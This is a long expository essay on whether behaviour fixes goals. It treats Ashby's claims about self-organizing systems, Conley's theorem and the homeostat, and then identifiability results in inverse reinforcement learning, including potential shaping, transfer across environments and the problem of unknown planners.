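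The eight-state system narrows its possibilities in this way. If it could have started in any state, then after one step it must be in a, b, c, g or h, and after two steps in b, c, g or h. But selection in this sense involves no preference, just as loose stones roll down a hillside to the valley floor without preferring it. Ashby also concluded that every isolated system with unchanging laws will develop organisms adapted to their environments, but that conclusion needs far more than his argument provides. A state that persists is adapted to the law only in the weak sense that it can persist under that law, which is also true of a puddle.

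Some laws don't select at all. If no two states have the same successor, all eight states remain possible forever. Only 8! = 40,320 of the 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible laws on eight states are like this, about a quarter of one percent. So if every law were equally likely, Ashby would be right that systems in general select. He would be less right that they go to equilibrium, in the strict sense of a state that is its own successor, because about a third of the laws, (7/8)⁸, have no such state. But there is no reason to think that the laws found in nature are a random sample of the possible ones.

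### Conley's theorem

Most physical systems vary continuously and have infinitely many states, so there may be no last step to count down to. In the 1970s the mathematician Charles Conley proved that something like the step count exists anyway for flows on a compact space. A flow is a law that carries each state continuously through time, and in ordinary geometry a compact space is one that is bounded and includes its edges.

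Every such flow has a continuous function L of the state that never increases along any path. It strictly decreases everywhere except at *chain recurrent* states, those to which the flow can lead back with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. More exactly, x is chain recurrent if, for every distance ε > 0 and every time T > 0, there is a list of states

x = x₀, x₁, …, xₙ = x

such that following the flow from each xᵢ for some time of at least T leads to within ε of xᵢ₊₁.

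For a marble that rolls with friction in a bowl, L can be the marble's energy, which friction reduces until the marble comes to rest. If −L counts as a utility function, then every flow on a compact space climbs a utility function, so triviality also follows from a system's law of change. The utility function is underdetermined too, since 2L or L³ would work as well as L. In the eight-state system, one could give f the number 50 instead of 1, and the number would still fall to zero at the next step.

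Unlike the utility function over histories, L can be uninformative. If every state is chain recurrent, L stays constant along every path, and if the space is also connected, L has the same value everywhere. For example, a clock hand that turns at a steady speed forever passes through every position again and again, so L must be constant. "The hand minimizes L" would be just as true of a hand that turned backward, whereas the history-based utility function would still single out the hand's actual motion. Conley's theorem therefore provides a function that decreases only to the extent that the system leaves some states for good.

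### Systems that never settle

Ashby's claim that every system goes to equilibrium does not hold for some frictionless systems. A frictionless double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the bob of another, moves chaotically if it starts with enough energy. Two nearly identical starts soon lead to very different motions, and the pendulum does not settle into rest or a regular cycle.

The pendulum can't be drawn to an equilibrium, because of a theorem of Joseph Liouville. When each state is represented by the positions and momenta of the bobs, a small region of starting states may stretch and fold over time, but its volume stays the same. An equilibrium that attracted all the states around it would have to shrink this volume to zero. Henri Poincaré also proved that when the available states are bounded, almost every one of them eventually leads back to as near its starting point as one likes.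 All the states at a given energy are then chain recurrent, and L is constant along every motion. One could still call the whole set of states with that energy a stable set, but the pendulum starts in that set and so doesn't move toward it.

The principle of 1962 is about isolated systems, and in classical mechanics an isolated system keeps its energy. Pointing out that real machines have friction therefore doesn't defend the principle, because friction only moves energy into the air and the bearings, which a complete description would include. Ashby may have meant a different kind of isolation, since his earlier book describes cybernetics as the study of systems open to energy but closed to information and control. On that reading many machines do settle, but a counter that adds one every second with no upper limit never does.

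### Stability against what?

Even a system at equilibrium may not be stable there. A cube resting on its face and a cone balanced on its point are both at equilibrium, but only the cube recovers from a tilt of five degrees. Ashby makes the difference exact. Let a be a state of equilibrium, D a disturbance that moves the system from a to some other state, and T one application of the system's own law. The equilibrium is stable under D if

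Tⁿ(D(a)) → a as n grows.

The cone fails this test, and so does a billiard ball on a table, which just stays where the disturbance leaves it.

Whether an equilibrium is stable can depend on the disturbance D. A pencil standing on its flat end recovers from a tilt of one degree but may fall over after a tilt of five. Engineers who call a radio circuit stable are thinking of ordinary voltage fluctuations, not lightning. Ashby therefore insists on specifying the disturbances before calling an equilibrium stable, and warns that words like "stability" are "mere shorthand" for facts about states and paths.

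His warning makes his own argument much less trivial. "This system goes to equilibrium" rules out little, but "this system returns to a after any disturbance in D" is often false. An observer chooses which disturbances to ask about, but not how the system responds. The eight-state system, for example, returns to its cycle from every state, but not to its schedule. If a disturbance moves it from c to a, it reaches c one step later and stays one step behind its original schedule forever. An observer who thought its goal was to be at c on every fourth step would have to give up that view, but could still hold that its goal was to stay in the cycle.

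### The homeostat

Ashby's homeostat, an electrical machine he built in the 1940s, is a better candidate for having a goal. Its first part has four needles that act on one another through coils. Depending on the electrical conditions, the needles may come to rest at the center or swing to the ends of their range and stay there. The second part has a relay and four switches. Each switch has 25 positions, each with a resistor that affects how the needles behave. While the relay is on, the switches keep stepping to new positions. The relay goes off only when the needles are stable at the center. Counting the relay, the second part has 2 × 25⁴ = 781,250 states.

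Ashby explains the machine by a general rule about wholes and parts. A whole is at equilibrium if and only if each part is at equilibrium in the conditions that the other parts provide, so any one part can prevent the whole from being at equilibrium. If a change in the inputs sends the needles to the ends of their range, they could rest there, but the relay is on, so the switches step, the conditions change and the needles may move again. The machine can stop only at a setting that holds the needles at the center. Ashby admits that, in a sense, the machine "does nothing more than run to a state of equilibrium".

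A marble in a bowl and the homeostat both settle into equilibrium, but they respond differently to interference. If someone reshapes the bowl, the marble rests at the new lowest point. If someone alters the connections among the homeostat's needles, the machine steps through its 390,625 combinations of resistors until the needles are back at the old center, provided that some combination can hold them there. This search involves no drive toward order. Jeffrey Goldstein, introducing a 2004 reprint of Ashby's 1962 paper, attributes the machine's reorganization to randomization at its upper level. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, a page of reading notes, interprets the paper as a claim that there is really no such thing as self-organization.

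The center is special because Ashby wired the relay to go off there. He could have wired it to go off at the ends of the range, and the machine would have gone to equilibrium just as surely. Ashby (1962) makes this point in *Volume 23 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, noting that a designer "must select among the equilibria". An observer can learn almost nothing about the homeostat's goal from the fact that it reaches some equilibrium, but can learn a good deal from the fact that it reaches the same one after so many changes to its own connections.

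### The ball in a bowl

The best-known attempt to exclude the marble from goal-directed systems is Nagel's requirement of independent variables, which goes back to the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff's 1950 work. Two variables are independent in this sense if the value of one at a given moment does not determine the value of the other.

Nagel's model case was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms. The two are linked only by the way someone has connected them, not by a law of nature. For the marble, however, the laws of motion link the displacement to the force that restores it. Tugby, in *Teleology*, sees the negative feedback that the 1943 paper emphasized as one mechanism that meets Nagel's condition.

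Bedau showed that pendulums with extra parts satisfy simple versions of the requirement, and his replies to the more careful versions are also damaging. One such version requires the disturbing forces to be independent of the restoring ones. This excludes the marble, but it also excludes most systems that do have goals, because their restoring forces match the disturbances when they work properly. Nagel answered that the match must come from the way the system is put together and not from the laws of nature alone. Bedau replied that if the bowl is broken, displacing the marble no longer produces a restoring force, so the match did depend on the bowl's structure. Turning the bowl upside down also has the same effect on the marble as reversing the wires has on a thermostat.

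Requiring a complicated causal connection between disturbance and response does not help either. Bedau combines his rubber-band and magnetic pendulums and hangs the result from a balloon. A distant waterfall powers the magnet, and the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge controls the temperature of the rubber. These connections are very indirect, but they bring the pendulum no closer to having a goal.

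Nagel's condition also depends on what people know. Suppes (2012) explains in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* that the variables must be ones that no *known* law connects, and Nagel accepted this as an accurate reflection of the state of science. He had earlier pointed out that before Newton people regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and he left open whether the modern distinction always has an objective basis, although he was trying to supply one.

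One could instead count the marble as goal-directed. Tugby wonders why the ball in the bowl should not be goal-directed to a lesser degree than a homing missile, since it recovers from a much narrower range of disturbances. Unlike "everything has a goal", claims of degree rule things out. But range alone is a poor measure, because a boulder at the bottom of a deep valley recovers from larger pushes than a marble in a saucer and hardly seems more goal-directed. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) offers a more promising scale for agency, based on how many layers of organization an agent contains and how deep they go.

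Counting a marble in a bowl as goal-directed also makes it hard to explain failure. If a thermostat sticks and the room settles at 35 degrees, 35 is now the state to which the room returns. Bedau objects that a defective system would then simply be directed to the wrong goal. He proposes that the marble lacks a goal because its behavior does no good for anything. If an animal kept its balance using an organ built like a marble in a bowl, the same motions would contribute to a goal. This proposal excludes lit petrol and the painful nerve, which are stable but benefit no one. It works less well for an addict looking for another dose, who surely has a goal even if reaching it does only harm.

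### Active intervention

In their Principia Cybernetica Web article *Goal-directedness*, Francis Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn use energy to distinguish goal-directed systems from merely stable ones. They say a goal resembles a stable equilibrium in that many starting points lead to the same end. But a merely stable system returns to its equilibrium without effort, whereas a goal-directed system must actively intervene to maintain a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium.

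The marble fails this test because gravity brings it back and the bowl does no work on it. A heated room passes because without the furnace it would cool to the temperature outdoors. In *Semantic Control Systems*, Joslyn (1995) had already derived that control actively maintains a subsystem in a stable, dynamic equilibrium. This result justifies Ashby in inferring stability from control, but not the reverse.

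But Ashby's awkward cases seem to pass as well. Burning petrol uses energy to stay far hotter than its surroundings, a state that would not be an equilibrium without the burning. The painful nerve uses the body's energy to keep its impulses at the maximum. To exclude these cases, one would have to deny that a flame *intervenes* and explain what intervening requires beyond using energy to hold a state. A sensor whose reading controls the use of energy is a reasonable candidate. The thermostat has such a sensor and the flame does not, but the nerve remains a hard case because it is part of a sensory system.

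Heylighen and Joslyn allow a goal to be a range of acceptable states, a distance from a moving target, or even a function that ranks all the states a system could be in. Conley's theorem guarantees a function of this last kind for every flow on a compact space, so only the requirement of active intervention keeps their account from being trivial.

### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* has prompted a similar argument. Roughly, the principle is that anything that stays distinct from its surroundings will behave as if it were minimizing surprise, −log p(s), where p(s) is the probability of finding a thing of that kind in state s. Free energy is an upper bound on surprise that is easier to compute. Critics object that the principle applies to nearly anything that lasts, including a stone.

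This is mostly the same dispute as the one about Ashby. If p is derived from where the system spends its time, then finding that the system stays in states of high p is like finding that the marble stays at the bottom of the bowl. Friston accepts that no experiment could refute the principle, and compares it to the principle of stationary action in physics. Tugby notes that people have long seen principles of that type as nearly teleological.

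The free energy principle does add a condition that some systems fail. The system must have a boundary such that, once we know the boundary's state, knowing the state of the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. Particular models of what an organism expects can also be wrong. Some of the principle's defenders distinguish organisms from simpler things by how far into the past and future the models inside them reach, which is another way of making goal-directedness a matter of degree.

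## How far behavior fixes the reward of a rational agent

Ashby's argument considers only where a system ends up. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses much more information, namely the system's whole policy and how its actions change its situation, to infer the reward function that the policy serves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward and a program learns the policy. The observer in the inverse problem must also assume a planner, which is a way of choosing actions given a reward, such as always taking the best available action. Not knowing the planner makes the problem much harder, but even a known planner leaves much about the reward undetermined.

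Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that they wanted to model how people and animals learn and to build agents that succeed in a particular domain. They also thought that a reward function often describes behavior much more compactly than a policy does. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give a further reason from economics. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when a government changes its policies. Predicting what people will do under new government policies therefore requires knowing what they want, not just what they do now.

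### The zero reward

Ng and Russell proved exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for rewards that depend only on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, P_π the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, P_a the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a, and I the identity matrix. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every action a,

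(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 in every state.

The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the agent's expected total discounted reward from each state under the policy. So the condition means the agent never gains by taking action a once and then returning to the policy. Many rewards usually satisfy these inequalities, and the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, always does.

Among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell preferred one under which the observed actions beat the next best ones by a wide margin, with a penalty for large rewards. This rule of thumb can avoid the zero reward, but it is a prior, and the agent's own reward may not satisfy it.

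### Potential shaping

Even if the observer rules out the zero reward, there is a systematic way to change a reward without changing the behavior. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Assign any number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state s, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a history that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted sum of the added terms is

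(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first is left. The total reward for every action in state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), which doesn't change which action is best.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent in state s can go left for a reward of 0 or right for a reward of 1. Each direction leads to its own place, where the agent stays forever and gets 0 at every step. The agent goes right. Now let Φ be 10 at the left place and 0 everywhere else. Going left then gives a reward of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and each later step there gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. With discounting, those later steps add up to −0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729 − … = −9, so going left is still worth 0 in total. Going right is still worth 1, so the agent still goes right.

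The long series of small losses after the agent reaches the left place cancels the 9, so the immediate rewards alone would wrongly suggest that it badly wants to get there. If arriving there ends the episode, the losses never come, and the agent goes left for the 9. Under the original reward, it would still go right. To keep shaping harmless in such cases, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) requires the potential to be 0 at every state where an episode ends.

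Shaping can also turn one familiar goal into another. The thermostat's reward was −e′, where e′ is the number of degrees by which the room will miss 20 at the next reading. Let e be the error at the present reading, and let the potential be −10e. With γ = 0.9, the new reward is

−e′ − 9e′ + 10e = 10(e − e′).

This reward gives points for each degree by which the error shrinks and takes points away for each degree by which it grows. "Keep the room near 20" and "reduce the room's error" therefore lead to the same choices in any house with any heater, as long as the process goes on forever. They lead to different choices if the device can switch itself off for good and receive 0 from then on. Under the first reward, a device in a room that starts at 17 degrees does best to switch off immediately, because it can never receive more than 0 and would lose points while the room warms up. Under the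 second, it does better to stay on and gain points by warming the room.

Adding a constant to every step's reward is the special case in which the potential is the same everywhere. It too leaves the optimal behavior unchanged only if the agent can't affect how long the process lasts. For example, adding 5 points a minute to the first reward would make the device that switched off at once stay on forever.

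### What an agent's mistakes reveal

How much a policy reveals about the reward depends on the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determine exactly how ambiguous the reward is under the three planners researchers use most. An *optimal* agent takes only the best actions. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so it can take any action but favors better ones. Here Q(s, a) is the total reward for taking a and then acting optimally, and a larger β means fewer mistakes. A *maximum-entropy* agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

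How often a Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes is evidence of how much better one action is than another. With β = 1, the agent goes right about 73 percent of the time if going right is worth 1 more than going left, and about 95 percent of the time if it is worth 3 more. An optimal agent always goes right in both cases, so its behavior shows which action is better but not by how much.

For Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy agents, Skalse and Abate prove that the policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over next states. Redistribution is possible because a step's reward may depend on where the step leads, but the agent must choose before it knows this, so only the average reward affects its choice. If opening a door leads to a garden or a cellar with equal probability, a reward of 0 for both places gives the same average as 5 for the garden and −5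 for the cellar, so both rewards produce the same behavior. The reward for a step that can't happen may be any number.

An optimal agent leaves far more open. One can assign any number Ψ(s) to each state and then build a reward that fits. The reward only has to satisfy

average of R(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′) = Ψ(s) if a is one of the agent's optimal actions in s, and < Ψ(s) if it is not.

Ψ(s) is then the most the agent can expect from s. The other actions must have a lower expected value, but the difference can be any size.

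If the environment stays the same, all the rewards that fit a noisy planner, whether Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy, rank every possible policy in the same order, so the ambiguity is harmless. The rewards that fit an optimal agent agree on which policies are best, but in all but the simplest environments they can disagree about how the rest rank. For example, if someone always orders coffee when a café offers coffee, tea and juice, an observer can't tell what they will order when the coffee runs out.

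Noise also removes the zero reward as a universal explanation, because an indifferent agent of either noisy type would take every action equally often. It doesn't remove triviality. Cao and colleagues take any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function v of the state, and show that the policy is the best one for a maximum-entropy agent with the reward

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v(s′) after taking a in s),

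where λ is the weight of the bonus for randomness. If v is 0 everywhere, the reward is just λ log π(a|s), which pays the agent more for the actions that its policy makes more likely. This is the utility function that copies the policy in a new form.

In a world with 10 states and 4 actions, a reward that depends on the state and action consists of 40 numbers. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The other 10 are the values of v, one for each state, which the observer can choose freely.

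Econometricians faced the same problem in inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the result to 2002 work by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and to Cao and colleagues. A common remedy is to fix some of the rewards in advance, such as the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this method to a broader class of constraints. Such a constraint gives a unique answer, but the behavior provides no evidence for the constraint itself. If the anchor action has a different reward from the one assumed, the answer may still fit the observed behavior perfectly and then fail in a new environment.

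These limits also hold outside small, finite worlds. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a corresponding result for very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. Behavior in these settings cannot distinguish between rewards that differ by potential shaping or by changes confined to situations the agent has no chance of entering.

### When the environment changes

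People who infer a reward often want to use it in a new setting, where the guarantees fail. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition law or the discount rate changes, rewards that fit the old behavior equally well can have different optimal policies in the new setting. Any change to the transition law is enough, and so is any change to the discount rate, provided the agent's actions have some effect on what happens next. Skalse and Abate admit it may be surprising that even very small changes suffice.

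To see why, let the reward be k for the garden and −k for the cellar. When the door is equally likely to lead to either, the average is 0 for any k. If the door in the new house leads to the garden 51 percent of the time, the average is 0.02k, which is 10 points for k = 500 and −10 points for k = −500. By choosing k, one can make opening the door in the new house look as attractive or unattractive as one likes while still fitting the old behavior perfectly. Skalse and colleagues had proved the general result that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, a reward that fits the old behavior can give that action any average.

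Changing the discount rate has a similar effect on potential shaping. Suppose the agent that gets 9 for going left and −1 at each later step discounts by 0.5 instead of 0.9. The later losses then total −1, so going left is worth 8 and the agent goes left, though under the original reward it would still go right. The agent switches to going left once γ falls below 8/9, and a large enough potential brings this threshold as close to 0.9 as one likes.

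Both examples need larger and larger rewards as the change gets smaller. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rule this out by limiting the size of rewards and letting them depend only on the state and action. They prove that a reward inferred from one environment then works approximately in environments with a similar enough transition law. So although very little carries over if the reward can be anything, modest limits on its size and form are enough for it to remain approximately valid when the transition law changes slightly.

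The table shows how changes to a reward affect an optimal agent in a process that never ends. None of these changes alters the agent's choices in the original environment.

| Change to the reward | New transition law | New discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | Same choices | Same choices |
| Add a constant to every step | Same choices | Same choices |
| Potential shaping | Same choices | Choices may differ |
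| Redistribution over next states | Choices may differ | Same choices |
| Other changes that keep the same actions optimal | Choices may differ | Choices may differ |

The first two rows are harmless rescalings, like converting dollars into cents or measuring height from a different floor. The rest can attribute goals to the agent that would make it act differently in other settings.

### Agents whose preferences change over time

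The results so far assume that the agent discounts exponentially, so that each further step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor γ. Behavioral scientists have found that *hyperbolic* discounting often describes people better. Under it, a reward t steps away counts for 1/(1 + kt) of its full value, where k is a positive number. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with someone who is thinking of joining a gym. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, while going home has a reward of 0. With k = 1, buying and then exercising is worth

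−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

in advance, which is better than going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, and going home is better.

It is no longer obvious what counts as acting rationally. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent keeps making plans without expecting to abandon them, so it buys the membership but then goes home. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it goes home without buying the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave the same.

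Skalse and Abate consider versions of these agents that make mistakes as Boltzmann-rational agents do. The behavior of the naive and sophisticated versions fixes the reward up to a counterpart of potential shaping, which again lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount. But for all three versions and any true reward, some other reward produces exactly the same behavior but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. This holds in nearly every environment where episodes always end, unless the agent discounts the next step by exactly γ. An adviser who wants to know what the gym member would do with stable preferences may therefore not be able to determine this from the member's behavior, even if the adviser knows exactly how the member discounts.

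### Experiments in several environments

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why an observer may fail to identify a reward. No experiment can remove *representational* unidentifiability, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the optimal behavior, and a constant reward fits any behavior. *Experimental* unidentifiability arises when the behavior observed in one environment fits several rewards that would lead to different behavior in another, and further experiments can reduce it.

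In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It might care only about x, or it might also get a smaller reward from another square, y, which it passes through whenever a shortest path allows. Its behavior in a maze with different walls shows that y is rewarding, and its behavior in a third maze shows that it prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4. The observer can then begin to compare the two rewards.

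Amin and Singh show that very few experiments are enough if the observer can build any environment. They assume that the reward depends only on the state. The observer first finds the best state by pairing off the candidates and letting the agent either stay in its present state or move to the other one in the pair. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates, so 100 states take about seven experiments. The observer can find the worst state in the same way. Then, in each remaining state, the observer lets the agent choose between staying there and taking a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability α or to the best with probability 1 − α. By adjusting α until the agent is indifferent, the observer places each state on a scale from worst to best. This is how von Neumann and Morgenstern measured utility. For d states and a permitted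 error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

None of these experiments rules out the constant reward, so Amin and Singh allow their method to give any answer if the agent is really indifferent. That seems reasonable, since an indifferent agent has no goal for the method to misidentify.

Real experimenters are limited in the environments they can build. Amin and Singh also tested mazes on a 10-by-10 grid, in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. When they used a single maze, even the best combination of maze and settings misjudged some square's reward by more than 5 on average.

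Cao and colleagues prove that observing maximum-entropy agents in two environments can be enough to determine their reward when it depends on the state and action. Each policy fixes the reward once the observer knows the function v for that environment. If both agents have the same reward, the two formulas for it must agree for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 linear equations for 20 unknown values of v. If the environments differ enough in their transition laws or discount rates, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant. In the left-or-right case, a second discount rate distinguishes the original reward from the shaped one. Both make going right better by 1 when γ = 0.9, but when γ = 0.5, the original reward still makes going right better by 1, while the shaped one makes going left better by 7.

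*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Paul Rolland and colleagues, shows that the policies from two environments fix the reward up to a constant exactly when adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies the same. Adding a constant never changes either policy, and any other change that left both the same would also go undetected.

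An observer who relies on different discount rates has to know those rates. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that if the observer assumes the wrong rates, the set of rewards that seem to fit the behavior may not include the true one.

A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. Cao and colleagues show that the way the policy changes as the deadline approaches can fix the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the agent's actions give it enough control over which states it visits. This works because an agent with one move left has no later moves to plan for. If no final state has value in itself, an agent with the shaped reward will go left for a reward of 9 on its last move, while one with the original reward will go right for a reward of 1.

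These theorems about several transition laws apply only if the reward does not depend on the next state. Without this restriction, potential shaping would leave the best policy unchanged under every transition law, so testing the thermostat in more houses could never distinguish "keep the room near 20" from "reduce the room's error". For an optimal thermostat, adding an off switch would distinguish this pair, but changing the discount rate would not, because the total under one reward would still be a positive multiple of the total under the other, apart from a term that depends only on the starting temperature.

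### How different the environments must be

The exact condition assumes that the observer knows the policies perfectly. In practice an observer has a limited number of demonstrations, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the condition can then be badly misleading. In their example, an agent moves between two states and gets a reward in only one. In the first environment, its actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second, they have a tiny effect in one state and none in the other. Together the environments satisfy the condition, so perfect knowledge of both policies would fix the reward up to a constant. But the opposite reward, which penalizes the agent for being in the rewarded state, fits the first policy exactly and the second almost exactly. In a third environment, where the agent can choose to stay in the rewarded state, a policy based on the opposite reward does very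 badly.

They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different two environments are. The changes to the reward that an environment can't detect form a flat space, like a plane through the origin, and θ is an angle between the spaces for the two environments. The angle ignores the direction of the constants, which the spaces always share. If a reward makes both observed agents optimal to within an error δ, then a policy based on that reward falls short in any other environment by at most

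C × δ / sin²(θ/2),

where C depends on the planner and the range of possible rewards. If θ is close to 0, even a tiny δ allows a large loss. C can also be very large, so the theorem promises little unless the observer has a great deal of data. In tests on a windy grid, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour inferred a reward from two agents, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the inferred reward then worked better under a south wind.

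Feedback in some environments reveals more about the reward than feedback in others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. A learner taught on the first grid finds a reward that works on both, while a learner taught only on the second may fail on the first, even with unlimited feedback.

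Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose which environment to watch the agent in next. Their method first goes through the available environments in turn to estimate the reward roughly, then picks the environment that should reveal most about the parts that are still uncertain. They prove that the loss in the available environments then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. After the initial phase, the rate depends on how many independent features of the reward these environments can reveal, not on how many environments there are.

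In one experiment, the learner could choose among 100 random mazes, each with three goal squares. A version of the learner that skipped the initial phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as a learner that took the mazes in turn did after 100. The version that skipped the phase often chose mazes in which walls blocked off all the goals. The demonstrating agent is a maximum-entropy agent, so it moves completely at random in an open maze where it can't reach a goal. This random movement shows that none of the squares it can reach is better than any other, so even an agent that can't get what it wants may provide useful evidence about what it wants.

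An agent's environment can also include other agents. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an observer who watches one player respond to another and sees only one pair of policies. The observer may be unable to recover the player's exact reward, or even one that predicts the player's best responses to other strategies. As with the mazes, seeing the player in more than one situation would remedy this.

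More demonstrations help an observer learn only those features of the reward that affect behavior in at least one of the available environments. Villin and colleagues prove that the possible loss in a new environment has two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from features of the reward that matter in the new environment but did not affect behavior in any of the old ones, and it stays the same however many demonstrations the observer sees.

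## Inferring goals when the agent's rationality is unknown

An observer who knows an agent's planner can reduce the ambiguity about its reward by watching the agent in more environments. But nobody knows the planner of a human being. People misjudge probabilities, give in to temptation and forget things, often in systematic ways. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that when the planner is also unknown, behavior by itself reveals nothing about the reward, and argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

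### Every reward fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a pair (p, R). The reward R assigns each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner p takes any reward function and returns a policy, so the person's policy is π = p(R). They assume the observer already knows π completely, so observing more behavior would add no information. A pair is *compatible* with π if p(R) = π.

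Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward, including R.

So even complete knowledge of the policy π doesn't rule out any reward. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that returns π for at least one reward is still a candidate. Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because one can treat them as regions of one larger world, where a planner that ignores the reward can still return the person's policy.

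Suppose a person always picks cake over salad. The obvious explanation is that they prefer cake, but they might instead want to eat salad and lack the willpower. Armstrong and Mindermann concentrate on three stranger pairs of a goal and a decision procedure, which they call *degenerate* and which anyone can construct from the policy alone.

| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | Choice |
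|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: picks cake whatever the reward | 0 | 0 | Cake |
| Greedy: picks the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | Cake |
| Anti-greedy: picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | Cake |

With the indifferent planner, the person wants nothing and picks cake by rote. With the greedy planner, the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. The anti-greedy pair reverses the signs of both the greedy planner and its reward, so the person always chooses cake despite hating to choose it.

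The greedy pair's reward could have the same numbers as a cake lover's here, but the two differ when the person makes mistakes. If the person tends to leave the cake on the bus, the greedy pair's reward is 1 for leaving it there. This is again the utility function that copies the policy, so nothing the person does is a mistake under it.

### What a wrong guess can cost

Suppose a robot will choose this person's meals. Its *regret* is how much less total reward the person gets than they could have had. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents that see only a corrupted version of their reward. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

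The bound has a short proof, because if R is a possible reward, so is −R. Let M be the largest possible regret, and suppose that a policy σ has this regret under R. Write V(ρ) for the total that the robot's policy ρ earns under R, and V* for the best possible total, so that M = V* − V(σ). Then

regret of ρ under R = V* − V(ρ), and
regret of ρ under −R ≥ V(ρ) − V(σ).

The second line holds because under −R the robot could have followed σ instead. The two right-hand sides add up to M, so at least one regret is M/2 or more.

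If the right dish is worth 1 to the person and the wrong one −1, a robot that always serves cake falls 2 short of the best outcome when the person wants salad. A robot that flips a coin gets 0 on average, so its expected shortfall is 1 whatever the person wants. No policy can guarantee a smaller expected shortfall.

This is a worst case, and the bound doesn't make it likely. To say how likely it is, the observer needs to know how probable the policy is under each reward:

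P(π | R) = sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p).

This has no value until the observer supplies P(p), a prior over planners. The natural candidate is a prior that favors simple explanations.

### Why Occam's razor doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. One might expect such strange pairs to need long programs.

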